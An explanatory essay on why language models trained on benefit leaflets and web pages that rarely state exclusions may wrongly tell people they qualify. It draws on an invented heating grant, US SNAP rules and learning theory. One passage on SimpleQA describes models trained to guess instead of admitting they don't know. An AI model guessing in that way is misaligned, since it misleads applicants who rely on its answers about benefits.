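# How language models learn eligibility limits from text that rarely states exclusions

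## Eligibility rules and what a text leaves unsaid

An eligibility rule sets out who may receive or do something, such as get a housing payment, travel at a reduced fare or fish in a reservoir. It contains conditions that a person has to meet, and often exclusions and exceptions. Exclusions bar people who otherwise meet the conditions, while exceptions lift a condition or an exclusion for some people. The complete rule is usually in a statute, a tariff or a contract, but most people learn about it from a leaflet, a web page or a news story. The writers of these mostly describe who qualifies and often leave out who does not.

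Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text, and people now ask them about benefits, fares and permissions. A model can wrongly tell someone that they qualify for something or are allowed to do it, which is a false grant, or wrongly tell them that they don't qualify or aren't allowed, which is a false denial. The concern is that learning from text that rarely states exclusions makes false grants more likely. Assessing this concern requires some idea of how a model learns a rule and what a reader may conclude when a text does not mention something.

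### Recalling a rule and reading one

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first, broad training on text. It repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage, and a learning algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections, called weights, when the prediction is wrong. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes a later stage in which developers reward answers that people prefer and penalise others. In pretraining, nobody marks sentences as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) says the model receives "only positive examples of fluent language". If every page about a grant leaves out an exclusion, nothing in those pages indicates that it is missing.

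When someone later asks about the grant, the model can recall the rule from its weights or read it in the prompt, the text that a user or the surrounding software supplies with the question. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) classifies whatever in the answer follows from the supplied text as contextual knowledge, and everything else as parametric knowledge, meaning knowledge from the weights. *KScope* (2025) compared nine models on four sets of questions, with and without supporting text. The text raised the share of consistently correct answers for every model and every set, though in some cases it confused a model into guessing. Augenstein (2026) notes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that models often ignore supplied text when it conflicts with what they learned in pretraining. A model that wrongly tells someone they are eligible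 has therefore failed in a different way if it answered from memory than if it had the full rule in the prompt, and only the first failure could come directly from a missing sentence in the training text.

### An invented heating grant

Suppose a town pays some households €300 towards their heating each winter. The full rule has four clauses:

1. The applicant must live in the town.
2. The applicant's household income must be below €20,000 a year.
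3. Tenants whose rent includes heating cannot get the grant.
4. Clause 3 does not apply to tenants who pay their landlord a separate winter supplement.

Clauses 1 and 2 are conditions, clause 3 is an exclusion and clause 4 is an exception. To qualify, a person must live in the town and have a low income. Anyone who meets both conditions qualifies unless their rent includes heating and they don't pay the supplement. Paying the supplement cancels only the exclusion, so a tenant who pays it but earns €30,000 still gets nothing.

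SNAP, the main food-aid programme in the United States, has general requirements such as income limits. People who study more than half-time can get it only if they meet an exemption, and the USDA Food and Nutrition Service says they must still satisfy all the other requirements.

Three people in the town each have a household income of €15,000. Ana pays her own heating bill and gets the grant. Ben's rent includes heating, so he doesn't get it. Carla's rent also includes heating, but she gets the grant because she pays the supplement. Ana and Ben make a minimal pair, as do Ben and Carla. A minimal pair is two test cases that differ in one fact, chosen so that the correct answer changes.

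Now the town prints a leaflet: "Do you live here on less than €20,000 a year? You can get €300 towards your heating." Ben reads it and asks whether he can have the money. A closed-world reading treats anything that is not in the text or derivable from it as false. The leaflet mentions no exclusion, so on this reading none exists. Ben meets both conditions, so the answer is yes, which is a false grant. An open-world reading treats what the leaflet omits as unknown. A clause elsewhere may bar Ben, so he can't tell from the leaflet alone whether he qualifies.

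If Ben takes the leaflet's sentence as strictly true of every low-income resident, his yes follows logically, without any assumption about what the leaflet leaves out. The open-world reading prevents that conclusion only if he takes the sentence as a default, something that normally holds. The textbook chapter *Complete Knowledge Assumption* writes defaults with a proviso that the conclusion follows from the condition unless something marks the case as abnormal. The two readings differ over that proviso.

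People read a text as closed, taking whatever it leaves out to be false, mostly because this saves a lot of writing. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gives the example of an airline's database, which lists the flights that exist. If it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, a user concludes that the flight does not connect them. Reiter's smaller example has four teachers, three students and four facts about who teaches whom. Listing who does not teach whom would take eight more entries, and the ratio of negative to positive facts generally rises as a domain grows. But Reiter points out that this shortcut presumes total knowledge of the domain. An airline has that knowledge of its own flights, but someone reading a leaflet about a grant does not have total knowledge of the grant.

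Readers also expect writers to be helpful. *Complete Knowledge Assumption* gives the example of a holiday resort. A customer who is told that the resort is on the beach assumes that guests can reach the beach and swim there, because a cooperative source would mention it if they could not. Ben reasonably makes the same kind of assumption about his rent, and the leaflet's author is at fault for leaving out what he needed to know.

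### Omissions that grant and omissions that deny

The town notices the problem and reprints the leaflet with one more sentence: "Not available if your rent includes heating." Ben now gets the right answer. Carla does not, because the new leaflet leaves out the exception. A closed-world reading of the two leaflets gives these results:

| Resident | Full rule | Leaflet with conditions only | Leaflet with conditions and exclusion |
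|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, pays her own heating bill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben, heating included in the rent | No | Yes (false grant) | No |
| Carla, heating included, pays the supplement | Yes | Yes | No (false denial) |

Carla's yes under the first leaflet is correct only by luck, because two omissions cancelled out. Adding a true sentence about the exclusion fixed one answer and broke another, so simply writing more exclusions into a text is a problematic way to prevent false grants. An open-world reading avoids both errors, but it leaves all six answers from the leaflets undecided, including Ana's, and a service that sends every applicant like Ana to check the regulations is of little use.

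People make both mistakes too. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) recounts *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), in which an agent told a farmer that his entire wheat crop qualified for federal insurance, although the regulation excluded the part that was reseeded. The crop failed, and the Court refused to order payment for the excluded part. After the 2014 Farm Bill, media reports made the opposite mistake by suggesting that the law had ended SNAP for college students, which would have left students who believed them with no reason to apply. CLASP, a US anti-poverty organisation, corrects these reports in its *SNAP Policy Brief College Student Eligibility Update* (2022), explaining that the law had modified one exception to the student restriction and that most if not all of the students then eligible would stay eligible.

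So far everyone in the example meets the leaflet's conditions. Dora lives in the town but has an income of €25,000. Literally, "if your income is below €20,000, you can get the grant" leaves her case open, but most people would take "if" to mean "only if". Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) measured this habit in 313 people and 25 models, in four languages, in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*. In a typical item, Mary promised Paul €50 if he mowed the lawn, the lawn has not been mowed, and the question is whether Paul got the money. On average, people answered no, the "only if" answer, in more than 88 per cent of such cases. Twelve models kept close to the logical truth table, on which an unmet condition leaves the outcome open. Eight took every "if" as "if and only if", even in "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", where the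 pizza does not depend on John. The other five were less regular.

Morosi and colleagues counted "no" as the correct answer to the lawn question because people tend to answer that way, which is fair for a study of human-like reasoning. For an eligibility question, the literal reading may be safer. Reading "if" as "only if" gives the right answer for Dora under the invented rule, but if the town also ran a scheme for pensioners on higher incomes and left it off the leaflet, the same reading would produce a false denial. Neither reading helps with Ben, who meets the stated condition. The models tested date from October and November 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may split differently, but the results show that two models can draw different conclusions from the same gap in the same sentence.

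### Not forbidden, or expressly allowed

Permissions add another ambiguity. In *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963), Georg Henrik von Wright distinguishes two senses of permission. An act is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it. It is strongly permitted if it is also subject to the authority's rules, which roughly means that the authority has considered the act and decided to allow it, or that the permission follows logically from other rules it has issued. Von Wright needs the distinction because no authority can list every possible act. New kinds of act keep appearing, and there are always many that a given lawmaker has never thought about.

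*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) illustrates the difference with pets. A set of rules expressly allows people to have cats or not to have them, but contains nothing about bobcats. Having a bobcat therefore breaks no rule, even though it isn't expressly permitted.

Weak permission is not enough to claim money from a public body. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with impaired eyesight, drew a disability annuity that he would lose if he earned 80 per cent or more of his old job's current pay. In 1986 he had the chance to work overtime as a school-bus driver and asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist relied on a repealed rule, under which the annuity ended only after two successive years over the limit. Since 1982 one year had been enough. Richmond earned $19,936 that year and lost six months of payments, totalling $3,993. The U.S. Supreme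 Court held that wrong advice from an official could not oblige the government to pay, because the Treasury may pay out money only where a statute authorises it. An outdated form caused this false grant, not an omitted exclusion, but the principle also means that Ben has no claim merely because nothing in his leaflet bars him.

Ordinary conduct is commonly permitted unless a rule forbids it, so a visitor may fly a kite in a park whose by-laws don't mention kites. A model that applied this default to the grant would treat ineligible people as eligible, and one that applied the grant's default to the park would treat permitted conduct as forbidden. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) observes that in law strong permissions typically state exceptions to obligations or prohibitions, as when a rule lets certain people into a restricted area. Clause 4 is a strong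 permission of this kind for Carla. If a text leaves it out, she cannot infer it from the absence of a ban, because clause 3 is a ban.

A writer can remove some of the doubt by adding a closing clause, a sentence saying that nothing beyond the listed cases is allowed. Von Wright shows that such a clause needs careful wording. Suppose a set of rules forbids whatever it does not permit, and doesn't mention whistling. Then it permits neither whistling nor refraining from it, so it forbids both, and nobody can comply. The workable version forbids only doing the acts that no rule permits, not refraining from them. On the heating leaflet, the clause might read "Nobody else can get this grant." That settles Dora's case but doesn't help Ben, who is among the people the leaflet describes, and it may even make matters worse for him by making the leaflet look complete.

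### Three links

The hypothesis about language models is that texts omit exclusions, that models therefore learn eligibility rules without them, and that models then treat too many cases as eligible. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because each could be true or false regardless of the others.

The first link is a claim about writing, and two tendencies make it plausible. Reporting bias is the gap between how often people write about things and how often those things are true or happen, which researchers have measured even for the colours of objects. Positivity bias is a tendency to write about what is available or favourable rather than what is refused or unfavourable. To establish the link for eligibility, someone has to compare public descriptions with the full rules and count what is missing. Even then, omissions in a leaflet would not prove that the training data lacks the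 exclusions, since it may also include the statute, the regulations and complaints from people in Ben's position.

Evidence for the second link has to come from models, and wrong answers alone are not enough. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that the main obstacle to factual accuracy in leading models is recalling facts they have stored, and that recall fails most on rare facts and on questions that reverse the direction in which the model learned the fact. An obscure exclusion is the sort of fact a model might store but fail to recall. The same work found that letting a model reason before it answers can help recall. If Ben's false grant disappears when the model thinks for longer, the exclusion was probably in the training text, and the case no longer supports the omission hypothesis.

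The third link is about the direction of errors, and guessing is a rival explanation. OpenAI argues that common tests reward guessing because they count correct answers and give nothing for admitting ignorance. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, its o4-mini model declined to answer 1 per cent of the time, was wrong on 75 per cent and was right on 24 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent, was wrong on 26 per cent and was right on 22 per cent, so it scored slightly lower on accuracy despite making far fewer errors. A model trained to do well on such tests would give Ben a yes or a no when "the leaflet does not settle it" is the better reply. But guessing alone favours neither answer, so it predicts errors in both directions, whereas the omission hypothesis predicts more false grants than false refusals. Fine-tuning could push either way, towards answers that please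 the person asking or towards caution. A test therefore needs cases like Carla's as well as cases like Ben's, because a model that refused everybody would get a perfect score on Ben's kind alone.

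## How institutions describe who qualifies

The first link is the claim that public descriptions leave out exclusions. Most research on how institutions write has measured tone rather than content, by counting favourable and unfavourable words. Tone is relevant because a writer who prefers good news has a motive to skip restrictions. But a text can sound cheerful and still contain every exclusion, so these word counts can't show whether exclusions are missing.

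### Tone in company reports and scientific abstracts

The Pollyanna hypothesis is that people use positive words more often than negative ones. *The power of language in corporate financial reports* (Slattery, 2014) describes a 1981 study in which Hildebrandt and Snyder applied the hypothesis to business writing. They collected twelve annual letters to stockholders from 1975, a bad year, and twelve from 1977, a good one, all from companies in the Dow Jones Industrials. After 100 graduate business students had picked the positive word in each of 356 pairs of opposites, Hildebrandt and Snyder searched the letters for the words in those pairs and classed each occurrence, in context, as positive, negative or neutral. In the 1977 letters, 79.5 per cent of the occurrences were positive, and in the 1975 letters 68.9 per cent still were.

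Context mattered because "increase" is on the list of positive words, but one letter used it to describe OPEC raising the price of crude oil. The sample is small, though, and a company has more reason to please its shareholders than a benefits office has to please applicants.

Thomas (1997), whose work Slattery also reviews, followed the management letters of a single company as it went from profit in 1984 to loss in 1988. "We" was the starting point of 75 per cent of the clauses she analysed in 1984 and 27 per cent in 1988. Impersonal subjects, such as the market for machine tools, replaced it. The letters admitted to bad years, but management had distanced itself from the losses.

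Some corporate optimism is accurate. *Beyond the Numbers*, an analysis of about 24,000 earnings press releases from 1998 to 2003, found that optimistic language was associated with better later performance. CFA Institute (2014) summarises a similar result for 664 letters from the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies. Counts of positive and negative words depend on the word list used. *Words Matter* (2025) points out that a general-purpose dictionary classes "liability" and "capital" as negative, although they are ordinary technical terms in company accounts.

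Scientific abstracts, the short summaries at the top of papers, have become more positive over time. In *Use of positive and negative words in scientific PubMed abstracts*, Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte (2015) tracked 25 positive words, including "novel" and "robust", in a large database of biomedical papers. The frequency of these words rose from 2.0 per cent in 1974–80 to 17.5 per cent in 2014, while that of negative words rose from 1.3 to 3.2 per cent. Positive words showed no apparent increase in published books, so a general change in English does not fully explain the rise in abstracts.

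Later studies mostly agree. Halvorson, Wong and Feeley (2024), in *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts*, searched 112,916 abstracts for 139 "hype" adjectives. The share of abstracts containing at least one rose from 67.0 per cent in 1985 to 92.5 per cent in 2020, although 40 of the adjectives became less common. Yuan and Yao (2022), in *Is academic writing becoming more positive?*, found the same trend in the full texts of 2,556 research articles published in *Science* over 25 years. *Expressive Punctuation and Subjective Adjectives in Biomedical Abstracts for Scholarly Communication* (Furuse, 2026) is the newest and largest count, covering 23.6 million abstracts but only a handful of markers. "Exciting" and "interesting" have become more common since 1990, though both remain rare. Furuse warns that word matching cannot show what a word means in context,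 since "shock" in a medical abstract may mean circulatory collapse.

Language models now contribute to the trend. Times Higher Education's *AI's hyperbole 'making journal abstracts harder to read'* (2025) reports that, across more than 820,000 preprint abstracts, words such as "unprecedented" and "exceptional" became more common after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Future models will train on some favourable prose that earlier models wrote.

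None of these counts would detect a missing exclusion. They can also score stated exclusions wrongly, because a positive word after "not" still counts as positive. *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (2026) quotes a study in which negative reviews in English contained more positive words than negative ones. Most of the sentences with positive words in those reviews expressed negative opinions, which suggests that reviewers used phrases like "not good". A word count could likewise score "You are not eligible for free travel" as favourable.

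Loughran and colleagues came closer to measuring omission in a 2008 study that Slattery summarises. They searched American companies' annual reports from 1994 to 2006 for terms about ethics. Up to 2002, when mentioning the subject was voluntary, terms relating to a code of conduct appeared in less than 1 per cent of reports. Once the law required companies to discuss their codes, such terms appeared in almost 60 per cent. Some companies may not have mentioned a code earlier because they had none. Still, the increase suggests that disclosure requirements strongly affect what institutions publish about themselves.

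### What plain-language guidance asks for

Public bodies follow different writing instructions from companies. In the United States, the Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires federal agencies to write plainly. The section "Use positive language" in the government's current *Plain Language Guide Series* explains, "When we write negatively, we make it more difficult for readers to understand us." It advises writers to replace "may not … until" with "may only … when", and "is not … unless" with "only if". The guide treats an exception that contains another exception as a kind of double negative, and recommends rewriting the sentence "to emphasize the positive."

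An older rule, "Place the main idea before exceptions and conditions", appears as a heading in the *Federal Plain Language Guidelines, March 2011*. The Missouri Department of Conservation repeats it in a list for its own readers. The federal government took the guidelines offline in 2025 when it redirected the site that hosted them, but the Center for Plain Language has republished them as *U.S. Federal Plain Language Guidelines*.

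Writers can follow this advice on phrasing and order without leaving anything out. For example, they could rewrite the exclusion and exception in the invented heating grant as "You can get the grant only if you pay for heating separately from your rent, through your own bill or a winter supplement." This sentence is shorter than the original two clauses and gives the right answer for Ana, Ben and Carla.

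However, the exclusion depends entirely on the word "only". If an editor shortens the sentence to "You can get the grant if you pay for heating", Ben could reasonably think he qualifies because he pays for heating through his rent. Putting the main idea first is also risky, because whatever comes last is the easiest part to cut when a web page becomes a leaflet or a line in a newspaper. A writer who takes "emphasize the positive" as advice about what to include, and not just how to phrase it, would drop the exclusion altogether. Good advice could plausibly produce bad summaries in these ways, but showing that it does requires comparing the summaries with the actual rules.

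### The SNAP page and the regulation

SNAP, the American food-aid programme, allows such a comparison. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service publishes a page of questions and answers on who is eligible. (The agency is now called the Food and Nutrition Administration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2026).) The rules are in part 273 of title 7 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and eCFR's *Certification of Eligible Households* gives the text as of 10 August 2026. Section 273.1 lists the main exclusions together and refers to other sections for details. The table compares them with the public page as it stood that month.

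| Who the regulation excludes | On the public page? | Exceptions on the public page |
|---|---|---|
| Students enrolled at least half-time | Yes | Mentioned, not listed |
| Non-citizens outside the eligible groups | Yes | Three ways to qualify |
| Residents of institutions that provide most of their meals | Yes | Two groups mentioned, of five in the regulation |
| People who fail to comply with work requirements | Yes | Some exempt groups listed |
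| Able-bodied adults who reach the time limit | Yes | Some exempt groups listed |
| Boarders, including people in foster placements | No | None |
| Households with a member on strike | No | None |
| People who fail to provide a Social Security number | No | None |
| People disqualified for intentionally breaking programme rules | No | None |
| People ineligible because of a drug-related felony conviction | No | None |
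| People fleeing prosecution or custody, or violating probation or parole | No | None |
| People convicted of certain crimes who have not complied with their sentence | No | None |
| People who fail to cooperate with child-support agencies, or owe court-ordered support | No | None |
| People disqualified from another assistance programme, where the state chooses to apply this | No | None |
| Recipients of Supplemental Security Income in "cash-out" states | No | None |

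The page covers only five of the fifteen exclusions, but those five concern students, immigrants, people in institutions and adults without enough work, who probably far outnumber the other groups, such as strikers. The page also gives exact income limits, limits on savings and detailed rules about vehicles. It is much fuller than the invented heating leaflet, and it shows that official pages don't always list only good news.

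Leaving out exclusions can still lead a reader to conclude that someone ineligible qualifies. For example, a family of four loses its only income, $5,000 a month, when the earner goes on strike. The page gives a gross income limit of $3,483 a month for a household of that size, so a reader who assumes the page lists every rule would conclude that the family qualifies. Under the regulation, a household with a striking member is eligible only if it was already eligible the day before the strike. The state also has to count the striker's earlier income if it was higher than the current income. In a state that applies the standard limits, the family is ineligible because its income before the strike was over the limit.

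Adding "Strikers cannot get SNAP" to the page would correct that answer, but it would mislead other people, because a poorer family that qualified before the strike can still qualify during it. Workers whose employer has locked them out don't count as strikers, and neither do truck drivers who have nothing to deliver because of someone else's strike.

The page's answer about institutions shows the same problem in a sentence that USDA did include. It explains that people normally can't get SNAP if an institution gives them most of their meals, and then adds: "There are exceptions for elderly persons and disabled persons." The regulation has five exceptions:

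- residents of federally subsidised housing for the elderly;
- people in drug or alcohol treatment centres, and their children who live there with them;
- disabled or blind people in group living arrangements;
- women, with or without children, who are staying temporarily in a shelter for battered women;
- residents of public or nonprofit homeless shelters.

A man in a homeless shelter that serves most of his meals might read the page, see that he is neither elderly nor disabled, and wrongly conclude that he doesn't qualify. An older man in a commercial care home might wrongly conclude that he does, because the regulation's exception for the elderly covers only federally subsidised housing. One short sentence can cause both errors because it omits three exceptions and describes a fourth too broadly.

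USDA does not present the page as complete. It describes the requirements as "including resource and income limits", mentions further "non-financial eligibility rules", and leaves the decision to the reader's state agency. These statements give good reason for an open-world reading, in which unlisted requirements may still apply. But they appear outside the income table, so someone who copies only the table loses them.

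Some exclusions missing from the main public page appear elsewhere in the public record. On a separate page, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service tells applicants that everyone applying must have a Social Security number or apply for one. The regulation also requires states to warn every applicant household in writing that anyone who doesn't provide a number will be refused.

The two USDA pages differ in tone, but both mean that some non-citizens qualify for SNAP and others don't. One sounds welcoming because it states that "many non-citizens are eligible", while the other sounds restrictive because it states that the law limits SNAP to citizens and "certain lawfully present non-citizens". Arkansas Department of Human Services' *SNAP Eligibility* lists "Cooperation with child support" as an eligibility factor, which conveys an exclusion that the main federal page omits, without using a negative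 word. The same list includes "U.S. citizenship or legal alien status", which is broader than the federal rule and could lead to a false grant of eligibility for someone who is in the country legally but outside the eligible groups.

Outdated text is a separate source of error. According to a banner on the main USDA page, the agency has not finished adding changes from a 2025 law, including those to the work requirements and non-citizen eligibility. Below the banner, the page still lists veterans and people experiencing homelessness among the groups that may be exempt from the work requirements. A reader can't tell from the page whether those exemptions still apply. If a model gave a wrong answer about them, outdated text would be as likely a cause as missing text.

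### Why agencies leave things out

National pages are brief partly because some rules vary by state. Most states have adopted broader income or savings limits for SNAP, and each state decides whether to exclude people disqualified by another assistance programme.

Agencies and charities worry about discouraging people who qualify. The National Council on Aging publishes the SNAP income limits for older Americans with the warning "Don't assume you're not eligible." Many households with an older or disabled member can earn more than the gross income limit and still qualify. A long list of exclusions might make them give up before they reach the rule that helps them.

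The two errors also have different consequences for a person reading the page. Someone who wrongly thinks they qualify can apply, and the state will check the application, usually within 30 days, before it pays anything. Someone who wrongly thinks they don't qualify may never apply. Even a delay loses an eligible person money, because benefits are paid only from the application date. An agency that wants to reach everyone entitled to SNAP can therefore publish a page that leads some ineligible people to think they qualify, since a caseworker will catch the mistake when they apply. A chatbot's answer gets no such check unless the user applies.

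A short description can also deter eligible people if it states an exclusion but omits the exceptions. The USDA page says that students generally can't get SNAP "unless they meet certain specific exemptions", but doesn't list any. *SNAP Access and Utilization* (2022), by the nutrition-focused consumer group CSPI, lists exemptions that include having a disability, working at least 20 hours a week and caring for a child under six. It cites a 2016 government analysis in which only 26 per cent of students from low-income households who were at risk of food insecurity received SNAP. Some of the others were presumably ineligible, so the figure doesn't measure how many eligible students missed out. But CSPI attributes part of the low take-up to the agency's failure to explain confusing student rules clearly. A student who works 20 hours a week could easily read the USDA page and not apply.

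## Learning a limit from examples of who qualifies

Someone who learned about SNAP only from the main USDA page would have to guess at ten of the fifteen exclusions. A language model is trained on far more than one page, but if most of that text describes people who qualify, the model also has to work out where the limit lies from cases that fall inside it. Mathematicians and psychologists have studied this problem since the 1960s, and their results give reason to expect false denials as well as false grants.

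### Why a guess that is too generous goes uncorrected

In 1967 the computer scientist Mark Gold described learning as a game, which *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) restates in modern terms. An adversary secretly picks one set from a list of candidates that the learner knows. It then reveals the set's members one by one, in any order and possibly with repeats, as long as every member eventually appears. After each one, the learner guesses which set the adversary picked, and it succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on. The learner never sees an item from outside the set and can't ask whether a particular item belongs.

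The sets Gold studied were languages, defined as sets of allowed strings of symbols. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) traces his motivation to a claim, now disputed, that infants learn grammar from correct sentences alone. The mathematics also applies to other sets, such as the people who qualify for a grant.

Leaving aside Carla's exception, a learner might have to choose between two rules for the invented heating grant. The wide rule covers every low-income resident, while the narrow rule excludes those whose rent includes heating. Everyone who qualifies under the narrow rule also qualifies under the wide one, so if the narrow rule is true, no example of a recipient will ever show that the wide rule is wrong. If the wide rule is true, someone like Ben will eventually get the grant, and a learner that guessed the narrow rule can correct its mistake. The learner should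 therefore guess the narrowest rule that fits the examples and widen it only when someone outside that rule receives the grant. This causes some false denials, but a guess that is too wide can produce false grants indefinitely.

But the cautious learner can never confirm that it is right. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the set of all strings with the set of strings of even length. However many even-length strings the learner has seen, the next string may have odd length, so no fixed number of examples can show that odd-length strings are excluded.

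Gold proved that even a cautious learner fails on some lists of possible limits. Suppose a loan scheme accepts people with debts up to some whole number of thousands of euros, or has no debt limit. An adversary choosing the examples first shows only recipients without debts and waits for the learner to guess a limit of zero. Then it adds a recipient who owes €1,000 and waits for a guess of €1,000, then one who owes €2,000, and so on. If the learner never guesses the largest debt shown so far, the adversary shows no larger debts, and the learner fails on a scheme with that limit. If the learner always does, every amount of debt eventually appears, so the scheme has no limit, yet the learner keeps guessing that it has one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a version of this proof with sequences of evenly spaced integers.

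In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin worked out which lists of candidate sets let a learner find the right one from examples of its members. Every set L on the list needs a tell-tale, a finite group T of its members such that no other candidate contains all of T and lies inside L. Once the learner has seen all of T, it can guess L without the risk that a narrower candidate is the true one. A computer also needs a method for finding the tell-tales. The loan scheme with no limit has no tell-tale, because any finite group of recipients includes someone with the largest debt, and a scheme with its limit at that amount would accept them all. In the heating example, Ben alone is a tell-tale for the wide rule. Every finite list satisfies Angluin's condition.

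The heating example is harder than this suggests, because a learner trained on text sees only descriptions of recipients, and these can omit the reason someone qualified. Suppose a newspaper correctly reports that Carla's rent includes heating and that she got €300, but doesn't mention the winter supplement that made her an exception. A learner choosing between the two rules will take her case as proof of the wide rule, reject the correct narrow one, and wrongly classify Ben as eligible.

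### What random examples reveal

Gold's adversary can choose examples that are as misleading as possible. If examples instead come at random from the people who qualify, the absence of certain cases becomes evidence that those cases don't qualify. Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001) treat learning from examples this way in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*. In one of their scenarios, a doctor knows a healthy patient's hormone level and has to judge which other levels are healthy.

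Their approach uses Bayes' rule. The learner gives each candidate a starting probability, called a prior, and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is how probable the examples would be if that candidate were true. It then rescales the results so they add up to one. If examples are drawn uniformly from the true set, a candidate that contains all n examples has a likelihood of (1/size)^n. Smaller candidates therefore have higher likelihoods, an effect called the size principle, and their advantage grows with every example.

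Suppose a benefit has an income limit of either 100 or 200 per cent of the poverty line. A learner considers both equally likely, then reads about three recipients, all with incomes below 100 per cent. If recipients' incomes are drawn uniformly from the qualifying range, each example is twice as probable under the tighter limit, because that range is half as wide. The three together are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as probable, so the tighter limit has a probability of 8/9, or about 89 per cent. After ten such recipients, its probability would be 99.9 per cent.

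Now suppose someone picks three people without regard to eligibility and then finds out whether each one qualifies. All three happen to have incomes below 100 per cent, and all three qualify. The limit did not affect who was picked, and these people would qualify under either limit. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability of the tighter limit stays at one half.

This second procedure would normally also produce some refusals, and a refusal at 150 per cent of the poverty line would settle the question. If a writer published all the awards but none of the refusals, the published cases would again be a random sample of people who qualify, and a learner that knew this could use the size principle. Leaving out refusals therefore loses information but does not by itself make the remaining examples misleading.

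### Typical recipients and small exclusions

The problem is more serious when writers also choose which of the people who qualify to describe. A charity explaining a benefit may well describe a family in obvious need, even if families with twice the income also qualify. The table shows how much evidence the three recipients provide under different ways of choosing them.

| How the three recipients came into the text | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the 100% limit |
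|---|---|---|
| At random from incomes that qualify | 8 | 89% |
| Under a 200% limit, writers would pick an income below 100% nine times in ten | 1.4 | 58% |
| Under a 200% limit, writers would always pick an income below 100% | 1 | 50% |
| At random from everyone, with eligibility checked afterwards | 1 | 50% |

A learner that assumes the examples were chosen at random will assign 89 per cent probability to the tighter limit in every row. If the real limit is 200 per cent, it will probably reject people whose incomes fall between the two limits. More stories about typical recipients make this worse, and ten would lead the learner to assign near-certainty to the wrong limit. These errors are false denials, the opposite of what the omission hypothesis predicts.

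Exclusions are harder to learn from examples, because most remove only a small part of the group that meets the conditions. Suppose one in twenty low-income residents has heating included in the rent. If the town excludes them, each remaining resident is only 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times as likely to be a randomly chosen recipient as under a rule without the exclusion. The learner would need 41 recipients, none with heating included, to reach the likelihood ratio of 8 that three recipients gave for the income limit. If it initially gave the exclusion a one-in-ten chance, it would need 43 to consider the two rules equally likely. For an exclusion that affects one person in a thousand, a ratio of 8 requires more than 2,000 recipients.

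Each of those descriptions would also have to mention how the recipient pays for heating, and someone writing about a cold pensioner has little reason to include that. The same learner could therefore set the income limit too low and miss the exclusion, so it would refuse some people who qualify and accept Ben.

Psychologists have not settled on how extra examples affect what a learner infers about a category. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, point out that two leading families of models make qualitatively different predictions. In models of generalisation, such as Tenenbaum and Griffiths's, more examples lead the learner to draw a category more narrowly. In models of categorisation, where the learner assigns a new case to one of several categories, a category with more examples tends to attract more new cases. If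 a language model treated "eligible" and "not eligible" as two categories and had read many more examples of the first, the second kind of model would predict that it judges too many cases eligible.

### What next-word training adds

A language model's probabilities for the next word add up to one, so giving more to one word means giving less to others. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that followed. If a word follows a certain context 30 per cent of the time, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives it a probability of 30 per cent. Absence therefore carries some information, as it does under the size principle, because a continuation that never appears where others often do loses probability even though no sentence marks it as wrong.

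From examples of who qualifies, a model learns which recipients people write about. Suppose the phrase "People who received the heating grant include" appears 100 times in the training text, followed 70 times by pensioners and 30 times by families. The model will then rarely continue it with tenants whose rent includes heating, whether those tenants are excluded or they qualify and nobody has written about them.

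When Ben asks whether he can have the money, the model has to choose between "yes" and "no", and the rarity of people like him in lists of recipients may not help it answer correctly. Suppose 95 of every 100 answers to similar questions in the training text are "yes", because writers prefer to describe people who can get help. A model that has learned nothing specific about rent will then lean heavily towards "yes". In this case, the same text would lead the model to leave Ben out of a list of recipients but tell him that he qualifies.

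Training text can also contain explicit exclusions, such as "Tenants whose rent includes heating cannot get the grant." For next-word training, this sentence is a positive example of English, but it is also a negative example of who qualifies for the grant. It could teach a model more about the limit than the 41 recipients did, provided that models learn properly from sentences with "cannot". Pretraining therefore doesn't have to be like the situation of Gold's learner, who never sees anything from outside the set. How much it differs depends on how often writers state exclusions.

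### Giving valid examples without knowing the rule

Gold's result seems hard to reconcile with how well language models write after training on correct text alone. Kleinberg and Mullainathan explain this by changing the learner's task. The adversary still reveals members of a hidden set, but the learner only has to produce members it hasn't yet seen, rather than identify the set. They proved that this is possible for every countable list of infinite sets, meaning one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if it never ends. After some finite point, everything the learner produces is valid.

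In easy cases, the learner can pick something that qualifies under every rule consistent with the examples so far. For instance, any income below 100 per cent qualifies under both income limits, so the learner can name new eligible incomes without knowing which limit applies.

Sometimes the remaining candidates share nothing beyond the examples themselves, and the learner needs a subtler method. At each step, it looks further down the numbered list and discards candidates that the examples contradict. A remaining candidate is "critical" if it lies inside every remaining candidate before it, so each critical candidate lies inside the previous critical one. The true set eventually becomes critical and stays so, because any earlier candidate that doesn't contain all of it is discarded when an item it lacks appears as an example. From then on, the learner can safely produce a new item from the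 last critical candidate it has found, because that candidate is either the true set or part of it.

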